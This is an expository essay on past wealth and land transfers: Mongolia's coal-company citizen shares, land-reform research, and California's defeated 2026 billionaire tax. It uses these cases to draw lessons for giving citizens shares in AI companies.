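The People's Party won narrowly, protests broke out over alleged fraud, and another coalition took office and adopted the pledge of 1.5 million tugriks. Then the price of copper, the main export, collapsed. The International Monetary Fund lent Mongolia money on condition that it give up cash payments to everyone. By late 2009 copper had recovered, and the government revived the pledge. It eventually agreed to pay 500,000 tugriks in cash and provide the remaining million in other forms.

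### A share price set by a promise

In 2010, parliament decided to give citizens 10% of the coal company free. Mongolia Economy's *Altankhuyag* (2011), a reposted newspaper interview with the deputy premier, reports that the government divided 1.5 billion shares among 2,796,341 people, or 536 each. Everyone born before 31 March 2011 qualified, so officials did not have to verify injuries or losses. The government later doubled the free stake, bringing each person's holding to 1,072 shares.

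Citizens could not sell their shares until the share price had settled, coal exports were steady and the mine had roads, railways and power. The head of the stock exchange planned comic books and a soap opera to teach people about shares, according to The Moscow Times' *Every Mongolian Gains From IPO* (2011). The newspaper reported that Mongolia wanted to avoid what had happened in Russia, where many people sold their vouchers very cheaply.

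Officials estimated in 2011 that 536 shares might be worth about $300, which would make 1,072 shares worth $600. But in April 2012 the state valued each share at 933 tugriks, in order to fulfil the election pledge, according to gogo.mn's *Earnings per share of Erdenes Tavan Tolgoi stands at MNT 48*. The arithmetic shows how:

1,072 × 933 = 1,000,176 tugriks

This was the missing million tugrik, worth about $760 at the time. That price valued the whole company at around $10.6 billion, roughly Mongolia's annual economic output, although it was mining only a small fraction of the coal it could produce.

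### Spending the windfall early

The cash came from the Human Development Fund, which parliament created in November 2009 to collect mining revenue and share it out. Mongolian economists had studied the Alaskan and Norwegian funds before designing it, according to Brookings' *Mongolia's Quest to Balance Human Development in its Booming Mineral-Based Economy*. But the law set no limit on the fund's payouts and counted loans and advance payments from mining projects as income.

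The fund paid each citizen 120,000 tugriks in 2010, then 21,000 a month from January 2011 to June 2012:

120,000 + (18 × 21,000) = 498,000 tugriks

People had to show identity documents to register, which caused delays but largely prevented fraud. When payments ran late, people protested, and in April 2010 they forced the government to commit to a timetable.

Yeung and Howes estimate that the payments cut the share of Mongolians in poverty from 47% to 34% in 2011. The money equalled 70% of what the poorest tenth of the population would otherwise have spent, compared with 5% for the richest tenth. The estimate assumes that nobody worked less and that the payments did not raise prices. Inflation was high in those years, so the real gain was probably smaller.

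In 2011 the fund spent almost 800 billion tugriks but received only about 300 billion in mining dividends and taxes. It filled the gap with loans and prepayments, including $100 million from Ivanhoe Mines, the foreign investor in the huge Oyu Tolgoi copper and gold mine. In 2012 the government moved $310 million from Erdenes Tavan Tolgoi into the fund. This left the coal company technically insolvent, and it had to borrow from a state bank and sell coal in advance, at a heavy discount, to the Chinese aluminium company Chalco. Citizens were receiving cash from a company they partly owned, and these payments reduced the value of their shares.

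The fund still owed 1.071 trillion tugriks when the government closed it, according to the Natural Resource Governance Institute's *Mining Lessons From Mongolia's Many Revenue-Sharing Experiments* (2020). That is about 380,000 tugriks for each original shareholder, on top of the 498,000 each had received in cash. A new savings fund inherited the debt and did not clear it until 2019, so mining revenue that could have been saved paid for the earlier handouts.

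### Selling the shares back

In May 2012, a month before a parliamentary election, the government offered to buy each citizen's shares for 1 million tugriks. By 29 May more than 1.5 million people had applied to sell, according to the magazine Mongolian Economy. A Financial Times report from that June, reposted by assa.mn, put the cost at about $1 billion, a tenth of national output.

Most applicants probably never got the money. Later accounts mention only elderly and disabled people selling all their shares for a million tugriks. The finance minister had put this group at about 600,000 people, according to Mongolia Economy's *MNT 2.4 trillion to be distributed to citizens by HDF reports* (2011).

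Students could exchange half their shares for 491,960 tugriks of tuition fees, and some people traded shares for health insurance. Just before the 2016 election, everyone could sell about a third of their shares for 300,426 tugriks, the value of 322 shares at the old price of 933 tugriks each. By 2020 about 1.08 million people still had all 1,072 of their shares.

### Delays, debts and theft

The listing was already late before coal prices became the main problem, because Mongolia lacked a suitable securities law and the government was caught between Chinese, Russian and other companies that wanted to develop the deposit. In October 2012 the company postponed the listing again because of weak coal prices and demand (Adiyaamaa 2012, *Mongolia pulls plan again to triple-list coal mine*).

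Three months later the company's chief executive postponed the listing until the mine had better infrastructure. The state was to provide $350 million to help the company repay its debts (Naranjargal 2013, *Tavan Tolgoi says facing financial problems, rules out 2013 IPO*), more than the $310 million the state had taken out of it the year before. The company cleared its debts in 2017 and paid its first dividend out of its 2019 profits.

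In December 2022 thousands of people protested in the capital, Ulaanbaatar, over the theft of coal exported to China. Police later arrested several officials and executives, including a former head of Erdenes Tavan Tolgoi, and courts have convicted some of the accused. The government put the company under a special regime and planned to sell its coal through open auctions.

Citizens' shares did little to prevent the theft. A movement named after the 1,072 shares had demanded open shareholder meetings and more information, but in 2020 the state still held almost 85% of the company and decided what it paid out.

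### What a shareholder has received

The company has paid dividends on its profits for 2019, 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The table gives the pre-tax amounts for all of these years except 2022.

| Year of profit | Dividend per share (tugriks) | Dividend on 1,072 shares (tugriks) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 90 | 96,480 |
| 2023 | 266 | 285,152 |
| 2024 | 266 | 285,152 |
| 2025 | 65.55 | 70,270 |
| Total | 687.55 | 737,054 |

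The 2023 figures come from AKIpress (2024), *Citizens of Mongolia to receive Erdenes Tavantolgoi 2023 dividend in April*; the 2024 figures from the Mongolian Stock Exchange (2025); and the 2025 figures from Oyun-Erdene (2026), *ETT to payout 2025 dividends to shareholders by April 30*.

Someone who kept all their shares has therefore received 498,000 tugriks from the fund and at least 737,054 in dividends. This is about 1.24 million of the 1.5 million promised in 2008. The tugrik has lost much of its value since then, so in dollars they have received about $600 of the $1,280.

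The shares themselves are worth something too. In November 2026 Prime Minister N. Uchral gave their value as 936 tugriks each, almost the same as in 2012, and said he wanted to raise it to 3,000, according to the public broadcaster MNB. A pensioner who sold in 2012 can be compared with a neighbour who kept everything:

| | Sold in 2012 | Kept the shares |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for shares, or dividends | 1,000,000 tugriks | 737,054 tugriks |
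| Shares at the 2026 valuation | none | 1,003,392 tugriks |
| Total in tugriks | 1,000,000 | 1,740,446 |
| Total in dollars | about $760 | about $510 |

The neighbour did better in tugriks but worse in dollars, and had to wait up to 14 years for the money. The 2022 dividend would have to be about three times the largest one in the table to close the gap in dollars. At Uchral's target price the neighbour would be well ahead, but even the lower price has not yet been tested on a market. The company now hopes to list in the first half of 2027.

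Heirs could not inherit the shares until June 2026. More than 135,000 shareholders had died by then, a securities official told MNB. The company now counts 3.5 million citizen shareholders, compared with the 2.8 million people who qualified in 2011.

### Bad luck and bad design

The fund had been borrowing to cover its payments since 2010 because politicians had fixed them during an election campaign. Its deficit widened in 2011, even though Mongolia's economy grew by 17% that year, faster than any other in the world. Taking $310 million from the coal company then left the company without cash when, by bad luck, coal prices fell just as it needed to raise money.

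Yeung and Howes judge the cash payments a failure overall, though they warn against dismissing the idea because of one badly designed scheme. They also found that the share of Mongolians who told pollsters they wanted the government to hand out mining wealth directly fell from about 20% in 2008 to 10% in 2014. Far more wanted the government to invest the money or spend it on health and education.

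In 2011 parliament banned campaign promises of cash from mining. The Natural Resource Governance Institute warned in 2020 that a newer version of the ban did not mention dividends, so politicians could still promise those. In 2026 Mongolians were arguing over the first dividend from Oyu Tolgoi. The National Wealth Fund law would put it in a savings fund that citizens are meant to use for health care, education and housing. More than 100,000 people signed a petition asking for cash instead, and Sonin.mn reported in November 2026 that President U. Khurelsukh wanted the money to go straight to every citizen.

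On 3 December 2026 two parliamentary committees backed a one-off law to do this, according to the news site Shuud.mn. The petition's figure of 857,000 tugriks each assumes a dividend of 3 trillion tugriks, but nobody will know the actual amount until the mine publishes its 2026 accounts. Mongolia elects a president on 25 February 2027. A deputy governor of the central bank expects the payment to raise inflation by 1 to 1.8 percentage points, while some economists expect 3 to 4.

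In February 2025 the government let shareholders take their coal dividends as cash, put them in the savings fund or donate them. Of the first 256,000 people to choose, 95% took cash, according to gogo.mn (2025).

### Shares in AI companies

A government that gave citizens shares in AI companies before the profits arrived could face the same pressure, because elections come every few years and shares that pay nothing are hard to campaign on. Giving out shares means a government doesn't have to guess how large the gains will be. Mongolia lost this advantage when it set a fixed price for the shares and offered to buy them back, because taxpayers then carried the risk that coal would earn less than expected. Borrowing against future AI dividends would likewise leave taxpayers with the risk that AI profits fall short.

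Some differences between the two cases favour AI shares. Mongolia's state already owned the coal company, so it could give shares away without taking them from anyone, but it could also empty the company's bank account. Private investors in an AI company would resist either move. If the company's shares already traded on a stock exchange, politicians also could not set the share price to match a promise.

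In other ways AI shares would be riskier. The coal stayed in the ground through the bad years, and the company earned 4.5 trillion tugriks in 2024, according to the Mongolian Mining Journal. An AI company that loses to its competitors may never recover. Mongolians could also keep earning wages while they waited for dividends. The company's profit fell to 1.1 trillion tugriks in 2025, and the dividend fell by three-quarters. A cut like that would be much harder on people who depended on AI dividends because they could no longer find work.

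## What studies of many land transfers show about politics and lasting effects

A single case can't show whether Japan's landlords lost land because a foreign army was running the country, or whether their tenants' children would have prospered without the reform. Researchers have studied such questions by comparing many countries or thousands of families. Most of this work concerns land, which governments have redistributed on a large scale for more than a century.

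### Dictators and landowners

In *Autocracy and Redistribution* (2015), the political scientist Michael Albertus used data going back to 1900 and found that governments redistributed land more often under dictatorship than under democracy. One might expect the reverse, because where a few people own most of the land, most voters would gain from sharing it out.

Albertus counts a transfer as redistribution only if the state takes private land for less than its market value and gives it to people with little or no land. He calls it land negotiation if the state pays the market price, and colonisation if it hands out land it already owns. Japan's reform was redistribution by this definition, but most of South Africa's purchases were not. *On the Political Economy of Land Reform* (2022) cites his estimate that, even by this definition, Latin American governments redistributed 128 million hectares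 between 1930 and 2008, an area slightly larger than South Africa.

His explanation is that every ruler, even a dictator, needs supporters. If landowners belong to the ruling coalition, a leader who takes their land risks being overthrown. If the leader came to power with other backers, such as army officers who own no estates, the landowners are potential rivals, and taking their land weakens them. It also reassures the backers that the leader won't change sides, even if they get none of the land.

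A split between rulers and landowners isn't enough to bring about land reform, according to *A Cross-National Analysis of Land Reform in Latin America* (2015), a chapter of the book. A legislature can cut off the money, officials loyal to landowners can stall, and judges can strike the law down. Dictators usually face fewer of these obstacles. General Juan Velasco, who seized power in Peru in 1968, dissolved the congress, where landowners' allies had weakened earlier reforms, and the officers around him had few ties to the landowning families. His government broke up the great estates within a few years. Occupied Japan also fits this pattern.

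Albertus (2011) also found in his dissertation, *Political regimes and redistribution*, that dictators who had expropriated landowners tended to stay in office longer. The causation may partly run the other way, because a secure dictator risks less by making enemies.

Elected governments have redistributed land mainly where the elite was already weak when democracy began, for instance after a revolution. More often, the elite helped write the new democracy's rules. *Landowners and Democracy* (Albertus 2017) measured the share of each country's population that depended on landlords or employers for access to farmland. Before the 1970s, democracy was less likely to last where that share was high. Around then, the relationship reversed in many countries. Albertus found that land reform in neighbouring countries and civil conflict explained the change better than landowners' growing ability to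 invest abroad. Landowners who had seen a dictator seize estates in a neighbouring country had reason to prefer elections if the constitution strongly protected property.

Owners of AI companies could react in the same way. If one country carried out a transfer, owners elsewhere might press for legal protections before their own governments tried one.

*The political economy of land reform enactments* (Bhattacharya, Mitra and Ulubasoglu, 2019) classifies 372 major land reforms in 165 countries between 1900 and 2010, and finds that transitions to democracy made reforms aimed at helping the poor more likely. This result and Albertus's finding that dictators do more may both hold, because the 2019 paper counts enactments, while Albertus's main measure is how much land changed hands. A new democracy can pass an ambitious law and then transfer little land, as South Africa did.

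### Scheidel's four shocks

The historian Walter Scheidel is more pessimistic. In *The Great Leveler* (2017), a history of inequality since the Stone Age, he argues that only four kinds of violent shock have greatly reduced inequality: wars that mobilise whole societies, revolutions, the collapse of states, and deadly epidemics. The Black Death, for example, killed so many people in fourteenth-century Europe that labour became scarce, wages rose and landowners' incomes fell.

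In Scheidel's view, the land reforms that changed the most usually followed war or revolution, or came from governments that feared one. The reforms in Japan, Taiwan and South Korea support him, since each came after a lost war or under a communist threat.

But if fear of violence counts as a violent cause, the thesis becomes very hard to test, since almost every government fears unrest. Velasco took power in Peru without bloodshed, but peasants had been occupying estates there and guerrillas had risen in 1965, so historians could disagree about whether his reform was peaceful or a response to violence.

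The economist Daniel Waldenström objects to a different part of the argument in *Richer and More Equal* (2024). He finds that wealth in Western countries became more equal during the twentieth century largely because ordinary people acquired homes and pension savings, not mainly because wars and taxes destroyed fortunes. This happened gradually and mostly in peacetime, but it depended on people saving from their wages. If AI makes most human work worth little, wealth can no longer become more equal in this peaceful way, and Scheidel's warning becomes more relevant.

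Scheidel's evidence is also of little help in judging the early transfers that writers on AI propose, because he looks for large falls in inequality. A government that gave citizens shares before a boom would be preventing a rise in inequality, which hardly shows up in such a history.

### Ireland's purchase acts

Ireland changed from a country of tenant farmers to one of owners without confiscating the landlords' estates. The British parliament, which then governed Ireland, passed a series of land purchase acts after 1870, partly in response to years of rent strikes, evictions and rural violence. In 1870 about 3% of Irish farmers owned their farms. By the First World War most owned their farms or were buying them.

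Under the most important of these laws, the Wyndham Act of 1903, the state lent the tenant the whole price and paid the landlord a bonus of 12% on top. The tenant repaid the state at 3.25% of the price a year for 68½ years. Suppose a tenant paid £20 a year in rent and the two sides agreed on a price of £500. If the landlord could invest the money at 3.5%:

tenant's yearly payment = 3.25% × 500 = £16.25

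landlord's receipts = 500 × 1.12 = £560

landlord's yearly income = 3.5% × 560 = £19.60

The tenant paid less than before and would eventually own the farm, while the landlord's income hardly fell. This was possible because the state could borrow more cheaply than either of them and taxpayers paid the £60 bonus. In Albertus's terms the purchases were negotiation, and landlords kept their wealth when they gave up their land.

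Parliament therefore didn't have to defeat the landlords, but the loans outlasted the political settlement behind them. In 1932 Éamon de Valera's government in independent Ireland stopped passing the farmers' repayments to Britain. Britain retaliated with tariffs, and the dispute lasted until 1938, when Ireland paid a lump sum of £10 million. A government that lent citizens the money to buy AI shares could expect similar pressure to cancel the debts, especially if the shares did badly.

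### A lottery on Cherokee land

It is hard to tell whether a gift of property has lasting effects, because recipients usually differ from other people. The US state of Georgia avoided this problem in 1832 when it allocated land by lottery.

The land belonged to the Cherokee, whom the state was trying to evict. Cherokee leaders fought the eviction in court, but in 1838 soldiers forced their people west on the march known as the Trail of Tears. In *Land Power*, Albertus (2025) treats seizures of indigenous land by colonial powers and new nations as a major part of modern land reallocation, so redistribution has often taken land from the weak and given it to the strong.

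Georgia had turned to lotteries after a corruption scandal over land sales in the 1790s. *Up from Poverty?* (Bleakley and Ferrie, 2012) describes a draw in which officials put about 85,000 name slips into one drum. They put 18,309 slips for 160-acre plots into another, with enough blanks to make the numbers equal, and then drew a slip from each drum at the same time. White men aged 18 or over who had lived in Georgia for three years could enter, and almost all of them did. The state excluded enslaved people, free Black people and Native Americans. Winners paid an $18 fee and could sell their plot at once without visiting it.

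Bleakley and Ferrie found 14,306 men in the 1850 census who would have been eligible to enter, and matched 1,758 of them by name to a published list of winners. As a check, they matched men from South Carolina, who could not have entered, to the same list. The South Carolinians whose names matched were no wealthier than those whose names did not, so the method itself was probably not creating a difference in wealth.

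Eighteen years after the draw, winners were on average about $750 richer than losers, which was roughly five years' pay for an unskilled labourer and at least as much as the plots were worth. Some of the gain was in enslaved people. In 1840, winners owned on average one more enslaved person than losers did.

The gain was spread unevenly. The poorest third of winners were about as poor as the poorest third of losers. In the middle of the distribution, winners were about $200 richer than losers at the same point, and higher up the difference was more than $500. Wealth was therefore more unequal among winners than among losers, although rich and poor had the same chance of winning the same prize.

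Some economists would have predicted the opposite. In their models, poor people stay poor because they can't afford the minimum needed to start a farm or business, and one large grant lets them escape poverty. The prize was large enough to turn a landless labourer into a farmer of middling wealth. Bleakley and Ferrie suggest that people instead differ in patience, skill or appetite for risk, and that those who would have been poor anyway tended to lose what they won. Winners who were poor in 1850 had claimed their plots about as often as other winners, so failure to collect the prize doesn't explain the result.

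This is a plausible reading, but the data compare groups and don't follow individual poor men. Some who would have been poor may have become rich, while others who would have been comfortable may have lost everything. Nobody recorded why winners ended up poor, either. Illness, a bad harvest or a cheap sale to a speculator would look the same in the census as impatience.

### The winners' children

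Bleakley and Ferrie (2010) followed the families to 1880 in a companion study, *Shocking Behavior*. In the main draw, winners' children were no more likely to go to school than losers' children, and winners' sons were no more literate, had no better jobs and were no richer as adults. Winners' grandchildren did not have higher literacy or school attendance either. However, one winner in a separate draw for plots thought to contain gold, a poor chair-maker called Wiley Webb, sold his plot for $10,000 and announced that he would educate his children.

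Winners had slightly more children than losers, but too few to explain why their sons were no richer. If winners had divided the prize among their children, each son would have been about $140 richer in 1870. Bleakley and Ferrie can rule out a gain of that size if the money would otherwise have earned much more than 3% a year. The Civil War, which wiped out slaveholders' wealth, does not seem to be the reason, because winners' sons were no richer in 1860 either. However, the 1860 evidence covers only 3,306 sons, and for 1870 the researchers could trace just 37% of the sons they looked for.

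In the same families, richer fathers generally had richer and better-educated sons. Wealth received by chance had no such effect, so the link probably reflects other things that families pass on. If the same holds for AI shares, giving them to today's adults could leave their grandchildren no better off.

### Freed people in the Cherokee Nation

The Cherokee resettled in what is now Oklahoma, and some of them enslaved Black people there. The Cherokee Nation sided with the Confederacy in the Civil War, and in 1866 the US government made it accept its former slaves as citizens. As citizens, they could claim unused public land by fencing and farming it. The federal government gave no comparable right to most freed people in the southern states, who had hoped for "forty acres and a mule".

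The economist Melinda Miller compared the two groups in a conference paper, *Free Land and Black Property Ownership* (Miller 2010), and later in a journal article, *The Righteous and Reasonable Ambition to Become a Landholder* (Miller 2020). The conference paper gives the share of male household heads who owned a farm in 1880.

| | Black | Non-Black | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cherokee Nation | 67.8% | 70.4% | 2.6 points |
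| Southern states | 12.3% | 52.1% | 39.8 points |

The southern census did not directly record the share of Black household heads in the rural South who farmed their own land, so Miller calculated it. About 43.4% of these household heads were farmers, and 28.4% of Black farmers owned their land, which gives 12.3%.

The advantage lasted at least a generation. In 1900, 90% of Black adults in farming households in the Cherokee Nation lived in a home the family owned, compared with 28% in the South. The Hoover Institution's *Forty Acres and (No) Mule Reduced Racial Inequality* (2022), Miller's own summary, reports that Black adults in the Cherokee Nation started with lower literacy than those in the South but overtook them by 1900. Their children were also more likely to attend school. In 1880, Black farmers in the Cherokee Nation were more likely than those in the South to plant fruit trees,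 which make sense only for people who expect to stay.

This comparison is fair only if the two places were otherwise alike. Miller argues that the Cherokee did not grant land out of goodwill. They had wanted federal officials to remove the freed people or settle them in a separate area, and a witness told a Senate committee in the 1880s that the Cherokee treated freed people much as southern whites did. Before the war, livestock was worth about $123 per person in the Cherokee Nation and $119 in the South.

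The Cherokee Nation differed from the South in other ways. Enslaved people were 15% of its population and 32% of the South's. Federal officials also gave the freed people there tools and seed and stopped others from driving them off their claims. Miller's figures therefore show the combined effect of land, supplies, citizenship and protection, and we can't tell from them how much the land alone would have achieved.

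The Southern Homestead Act of 1866 suggests that it would have achieved much less. Congress opened public land in five southern states to settlers, but applicants had to appear in person at distant offices, and Mississippi had no office until August 1868. Settlers got little besides the land and faced crop failures and hostile white neighbours. By October 1869 only about 4,000 Black people had applied, and many of their farms failed.

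### Why winners and freed people fared differently

The men who lost Georgia's land lottery were white and could vote, borrow and buy land elsewhere, so winning added to options they already had. Freed people in the South had almost no savings, little access to credit and few sellers willing to deal with them, so a farm could give them a choice they otherwise lacked. This suggests that a transfer does most for people whom others have shut out of ownership. Poverty alone was not enough to produce a large benefit, since Georgia's poorest winners gained so little.

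The terms also differed. A Georgian could sell his claim the day after the draw. A freed person in the Cherokee Nation had to work the land to claim it and could sell it only to another Cherokee citizen, which kept out richer buyers from the states. This limit on sales resembles a partial lock-up and may have helped families keep their farms. Neither study tests whether it did, because everyone within each group faced the same terms.

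The two comparisons also measure different things. Georgia's winners and losers lived side by side, so the draw shows how an extra prize affects one family when its neighbours get nothing. Miller compares a community in which nearly every Black family could claim land with one in which few could. A universal handout of shares is closer to Miller's case in how many people it reaches, but closer to Georgia's in that recipients would hold an asset they need not work and could perhaps sell.

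Around 1900, Congress divided the land of the Muscogee (Creek) Nation into private plots, giving 160 acres to each man, woman and child, including people the Muscogee had enslaved and their descendants. Drillers later found oil under some of the plots. *Black Gold* (Villarreal 2025) compared Black owners whose land produced oil with those whose land did not, and found that the two groups had looked alike beforehand. One of the owners with oil, Sarah Rector, was 11 when a well on her plot began to produce 2,500 barrels a day in 1913.

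Young owners who received oil money stayed in school longer and later moved into office work and to cities. At first they were no more likely to own a home, but by 1940 they were more likely to. As with South Africa's land grants, an early survey would have missed much of the benefit.

This looks like the opposite of Georgia, where sons of winners gained nothing. One possible reason is that many Creek owners were children, so the money was legally theirs, while in Georgia it belonged to the father. Another is that oil payments could be far larger than the value of a Georgia plot. Villarreal's result doesn't show how much owning land helped these families, because everyone in the comparison owned some.

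Villarreal also cites contrary evidence from Hornbeck and Keniston. When the Freedman's Savings Bank failed in 1874, many formerly enslaved people lost their savings, yet their descendants later looked much like those of similar people who had lost nothing. Wealth seems to have mattered a great deal for some Black families and little for others, and nobody has yet explained the difference convincingly.

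### What the records leave out

Most transfers are not assigned by lottery. Governments choose when to redistribute and to whom, and the conditions that make a reform possible, such as a defeated elite or a booming economy, can also make the recipients prosper. The South African land-grant study could use a waiting list for comparison, but few programmes have one.

Another problem for the cross-country studies is that a list of completed reforms leaves out failed attempts. Suppose dictators attempt 20 land reforms and complete 10, while elected governments attempt 100 and also complete 10. The list would include 10 reforms for each, although dictators succeeded half the time and elected governments only one time in ten. If the elected governments had attempted only 12, their success rate would have been 83%, but the list would be the same. Anyone deciding whether to campaign for a transfer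 needs the success rate, and to calculate it researchers would have to count bills that died in committee and plans that ministers dropped before publishing them.

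## California's defeated one-time tax on billionaires, 2026

In November 2026 Californians voted down Proposition 40, a one-time 5% tax on the wealth of the state's billionaires. Lists of completed reforms leave out failed attempts like this one. The proposed tax also came closer than any earlier case to a levy on an AI windfall, because about three-quarters of California's billionaire wealth was in technology and the AI boom had helped that wealth grow by 144% in three years.

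### Why a levy works only once

A one-time levy on existing wealth doesn't discourage saving if it comes as a surprise and everyone believes it won't be repeated. Owners can't go back and save less, and the levy doesn't take any of what they save afterwards. A yearly wealth tax does discourage saving, because it takes part of whatever people add.

But the same argument applies again a few years later, when people have built up new wealth and another surprise levy would do no harm to saving already done. The government then has as much reason to break its promise of a one-time levy as it had to impose the first. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. Savers can anticipate it, so they may not believe the promise.

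Suppose investors earn 5% a year and think there is a 10% chance each year of another 5% levy:

expected cost = 10% × 5% = 0.5% of wealth a year

That is a tenth of their return, so the "one-time" tax discourages saving about as much as a permanent wealth tax of 0.5%.

Barry Eichengreen's survey, *The Capital Levy in Theory and Practice* (1989), explains that a government can tie a levy to a rare event that it doesn't control and that anyone can verify. If people expect a levy only after such events, saving need not fall, even though nobody can rule out another levy. The arrival of transformative AI would only partly qualify as such an event, because people would probably disagree about whether it had happened.

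In 2020 the UK Wealth Tax Commission, a group of researchers, argued that linking a one-off tax to the Covid pandemic would make the promise not to repeat it credible. The Tony Blair Institute replied that pandemics, wars and financial crises keep happening, so people would expect another levy after the next one. *One-off wealth taxes* (O'Donovan 2020), a review for the Commission, examined two levies from after the Second World War and three smaller ones from the decade before the review, and found varying degrees of success.

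Several governments repeated their levies. According to the Economics Observatory, Italy, Austria, Hungary and Czechoslovakia imposed levies after the First World War, and Italy did so again in 1937 to rearm. Finland imposed one in 1941 and another after the Second World War, and the Netherlands imposed two after that war. Italy's second levy is an exception to Eichengreen's rule, since its government had considerable control over whether there would be a war.

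Eichengreen blamed most failures on delay. Owners resist a levy and can send their money abroad while parliament debates it. In Switzerland, the Social Democrats put a levy of up to 60% on the largest fortunes to a national vote in December 1922. Many wealthy people moved their money out of the country in the months before the vote, and almost nine in ten voters rejected the levy.

### The terms of Proposition 40

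The health workers' union SEIU-UHW sponsored the measure after Congress cut federal health spending in July 2025. The cuts could cost Medi-Cal, the state's health insurance for people on low incomes, up to $19 billion a year. California's legislature can raise taxes only with a two-thirds majority, so the union proposed the tax as a ballot measure.

The drafters tried to leave no time between announcing the tax and setting who owed it. The dates come mainly from the California Secretary of State's *Text of Proposed Laws*.

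| Date | What happened or would have happened |
|---|---|
| 15 October 2025 | Later large gifts and new charitable pledges stop reducing taxable wealth |
| 26 November 2025 | The final text becomes public |
| 1 January 2026 | Anyone resident in California on this day owes the tax |
| 3 November 2026 | Californians vote |
| 31 December 2026 | Valuation date |
| 2027 | Payment falls due |

Owners therefore had about five weeks between the final text and the residence date. *California Billionaires* (Boll, Saez and Zucman, 2026) uses a study of state estate taxes to estimate the effect of a longer warning. Those taxes take about 8% of a billionaire's estate on average and reduce the number of the very richest Americans who die in states that levy them by 35%. If billionaires responded in proportion, a 5% levy announced well in advance could lose 21% of the wealth it was meant to tax. Saez helped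 design the measure as an unpaid adviser.

The tax would have applied to worldwide wealth after debts, with married couples counted as one person. The rate, charged on the whole fortune, would have risen from zero at $1 billion to 5% at $1.1 billion and above. Someone with $1.02 billion would have paid 1%, or $10.2 million, and someone with $1.1 billion would have paid $55 million. Between $1 billion and $1.1 billion, an owner would have lost more than half of any extra wealth to the tax. Only one Californian on the Forbes list was in that range.

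The tax would have exempted directly owned real estate and most pensions, but a building owned by a billionaire's company would have counted towards the company's value. Billionaires could also have excluded $5 million of art and other possessions.

Billionaires could have paid the tax at once or in five yearly instalments, with a charge of 7.5% a year on the unpaid balance. West Germany's owners had paid their levy over 27 years at very little interest, which made it much cheaper than it looked. California's charge would have removed most of the advantage of paying over time.

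The money would have gone into a separate fund, 90% of it for health care and 10% for education and food aid. Nobody would have received a payment or a share, so the state would not have needed a list of eligible people. By the measure's own estimate, federal cuts to Medi-Cal would total about $190 billion over ten years, so even the $100 billion that supporters expected the tax to raise would have filled about half of the gap.

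### Valuing a company that nobody can buy

Most of California's billionaire wealth is in shares with a daily market price. For companies without one, the measure presumed a value equal to net assets on the books plus 7.5 times average yearly profit over three years. Galle, Gamage and colleagues (2026), some of whom drafted the measure, report in *Expert Report on the California 2026 Billionaire Tax* that Switzerland has used this method for decades.

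The formula badly undervalues young companies that make losses, so the measure set a minimum value. A company could not be valued at less than the price investors had paid in any funding round within two years of the valuation date, unless the owner had clear and convincing evidence that that price was too high.

Suppose a founder owns 20% of an AI company and has no listed shares. The company has $500 million of net assets and no profits, and investors recently valued it at $20 billion.

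value by the formula: 20% × $500 million = $100 million, so she owes nothing

value by the funding round: 20% × $20 billion = $4 billion

tax: 5% × $4 billion = $200 million

If she paid by selling shares that had cost her almost nothing, she would also owe income tax on the sale, at up to 23.8% federally and 13.3% to California. At those top rates, she would have to sell about $318 million of shares, or 8% of her stake, to have $200 million left. She would have owed some of that income tax anyway if she had sold later. Paying in instalments would cost $230 million in total, if the charge applied to the balance before each payment.

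She could also have used a deferral account, which was open to people whose tax bill exceeded the value of all their listed assets. Instead of paying $200 million, she would owe 5% of whatever she later took out of the company, even if she had left California. Her payments would then depend on how the company did. The table assumes that she eventually sells her whole stake and that no new shares dilute it.

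| Company's value when she sells | Her stake | Tax if she paid at the start | Tax with a deferral account |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $400 million | $200 million | $20 million |
| $20 billion | $4 billion | $200 million | $200 million |
| $100 billion | $20 billion | $200 million | $1 billion |

If the company had done badly, paying at the start would have cost her half of what her shares were eventually worth. Deferring payment would have given the state something close to a non-voting 5% holding in her stake. This optional deferral was the only part of the measure that would have let the public share in AI gains after 2026.

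Founders often keep extra votes when they sell shares. The measure presumed that an owner's share of an unlisted company was at least as large as their share of the votes. If a founder owned 20% of a $20 billion company but held 60% of the votes, her stake would be presumed to be worth $12 billion instead of $4 billion. The tax would be $600 million, or 15% of what she owned. The Tax Foundation, a research group critical of the measure, listed this among several ways the tax could far exceed 5%.

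Galle and colleagues reply that the rule did not apply to listed companies and that an owner could always submit an appraisal. The measure's text was a little stricter, because owners had to show by clear and convincing evidence that the presumed value was substantially too high. A founder with a recent funding round could probably have done so.

Funding rounds can also change a tax bill quickly. Anthropic was worth $380 billion after a round in February 2026 and $965 billion after another in May, when investors paid $29 billion for 3% of it. The tax on a 1% stake would have risen from $190 million to about $480 million. Founders therefore had a reason to delay raising money until 2027.

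Boll and colleagues found no sign of this. California companies received 60% of American start-up investment in 2025 and 82% in the first half of 2026, compared with an average of 48% from 2006 to 2024. But a few AI companies, mainly Anthropic and OpenAI, account for most of the rise, so the figures are weak evidence about smaller firms.

### Why the forecasts disagreed

Galle and colleagues estimated that the tax would raise about $100 billion. Forbes put the wealth of 213 California billionaires at $2.182 trillion in January 2026. A 5% tax on that is $109 billion, from which they subtracted a tenth for avoidance. Using July's figures, Boll and colleagues estimated $104 billion, or $128 billion if they included smaller billionaires whom Forbes had probably missed.

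Joshua Rauh and colleagues at the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, expected the tax to raise about $40 billion. Their summary, *The Fiscal Losses from California's Billionaire Tax Act*, starts from $94.2 billion and makes a large deduction for people leaving. It estimates that, after lost income tax, the state would end up $24.7 billion worse off. A later version of the study lowers the revenue to about $30 billion and raises the net loss to $38.9 billion.

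The state's Legislative Analyst, who advises lawmakers on the budget, gave a vaguer forecast in the California Secretary of State's voter guide, *Imposes One-Time Tax on Certain Taxpayers*. The Analyst wrote that the tax would probably bring in tens of billions of dollars and that the state might lose less than $1 billion a year in income tax.

| Forecast | Revenue from the tax | Income tax lost |
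|---|---|---|
| Boll and colleagues, main estimate | $104 billion | $0.15 billion a year |
| Boll and colleagues, if four billionaires left in time | $89 billion | $0.51 billion a year |
| Legislative Analyst | Tens of billions | Under $1 billion a year |
| Hoover Institution, first version | $40 billion | About $65 billion in today's money |

The last row looks very different from the others because it adds up losses that continue forever. Boll and colleagues note that the Hoover study discounts future losses at only 1.5% a year, so a loss of $1 every year counts as 1 ÷ 0.015, or about $67 today. Dividing $65 billion by 67 gives a loss of about $1 billion a year, close to the Legislative Analyst's upper limit. If the loss lasted only five years, it would total about $5 billion, and the tax would easily raise more than it lost.

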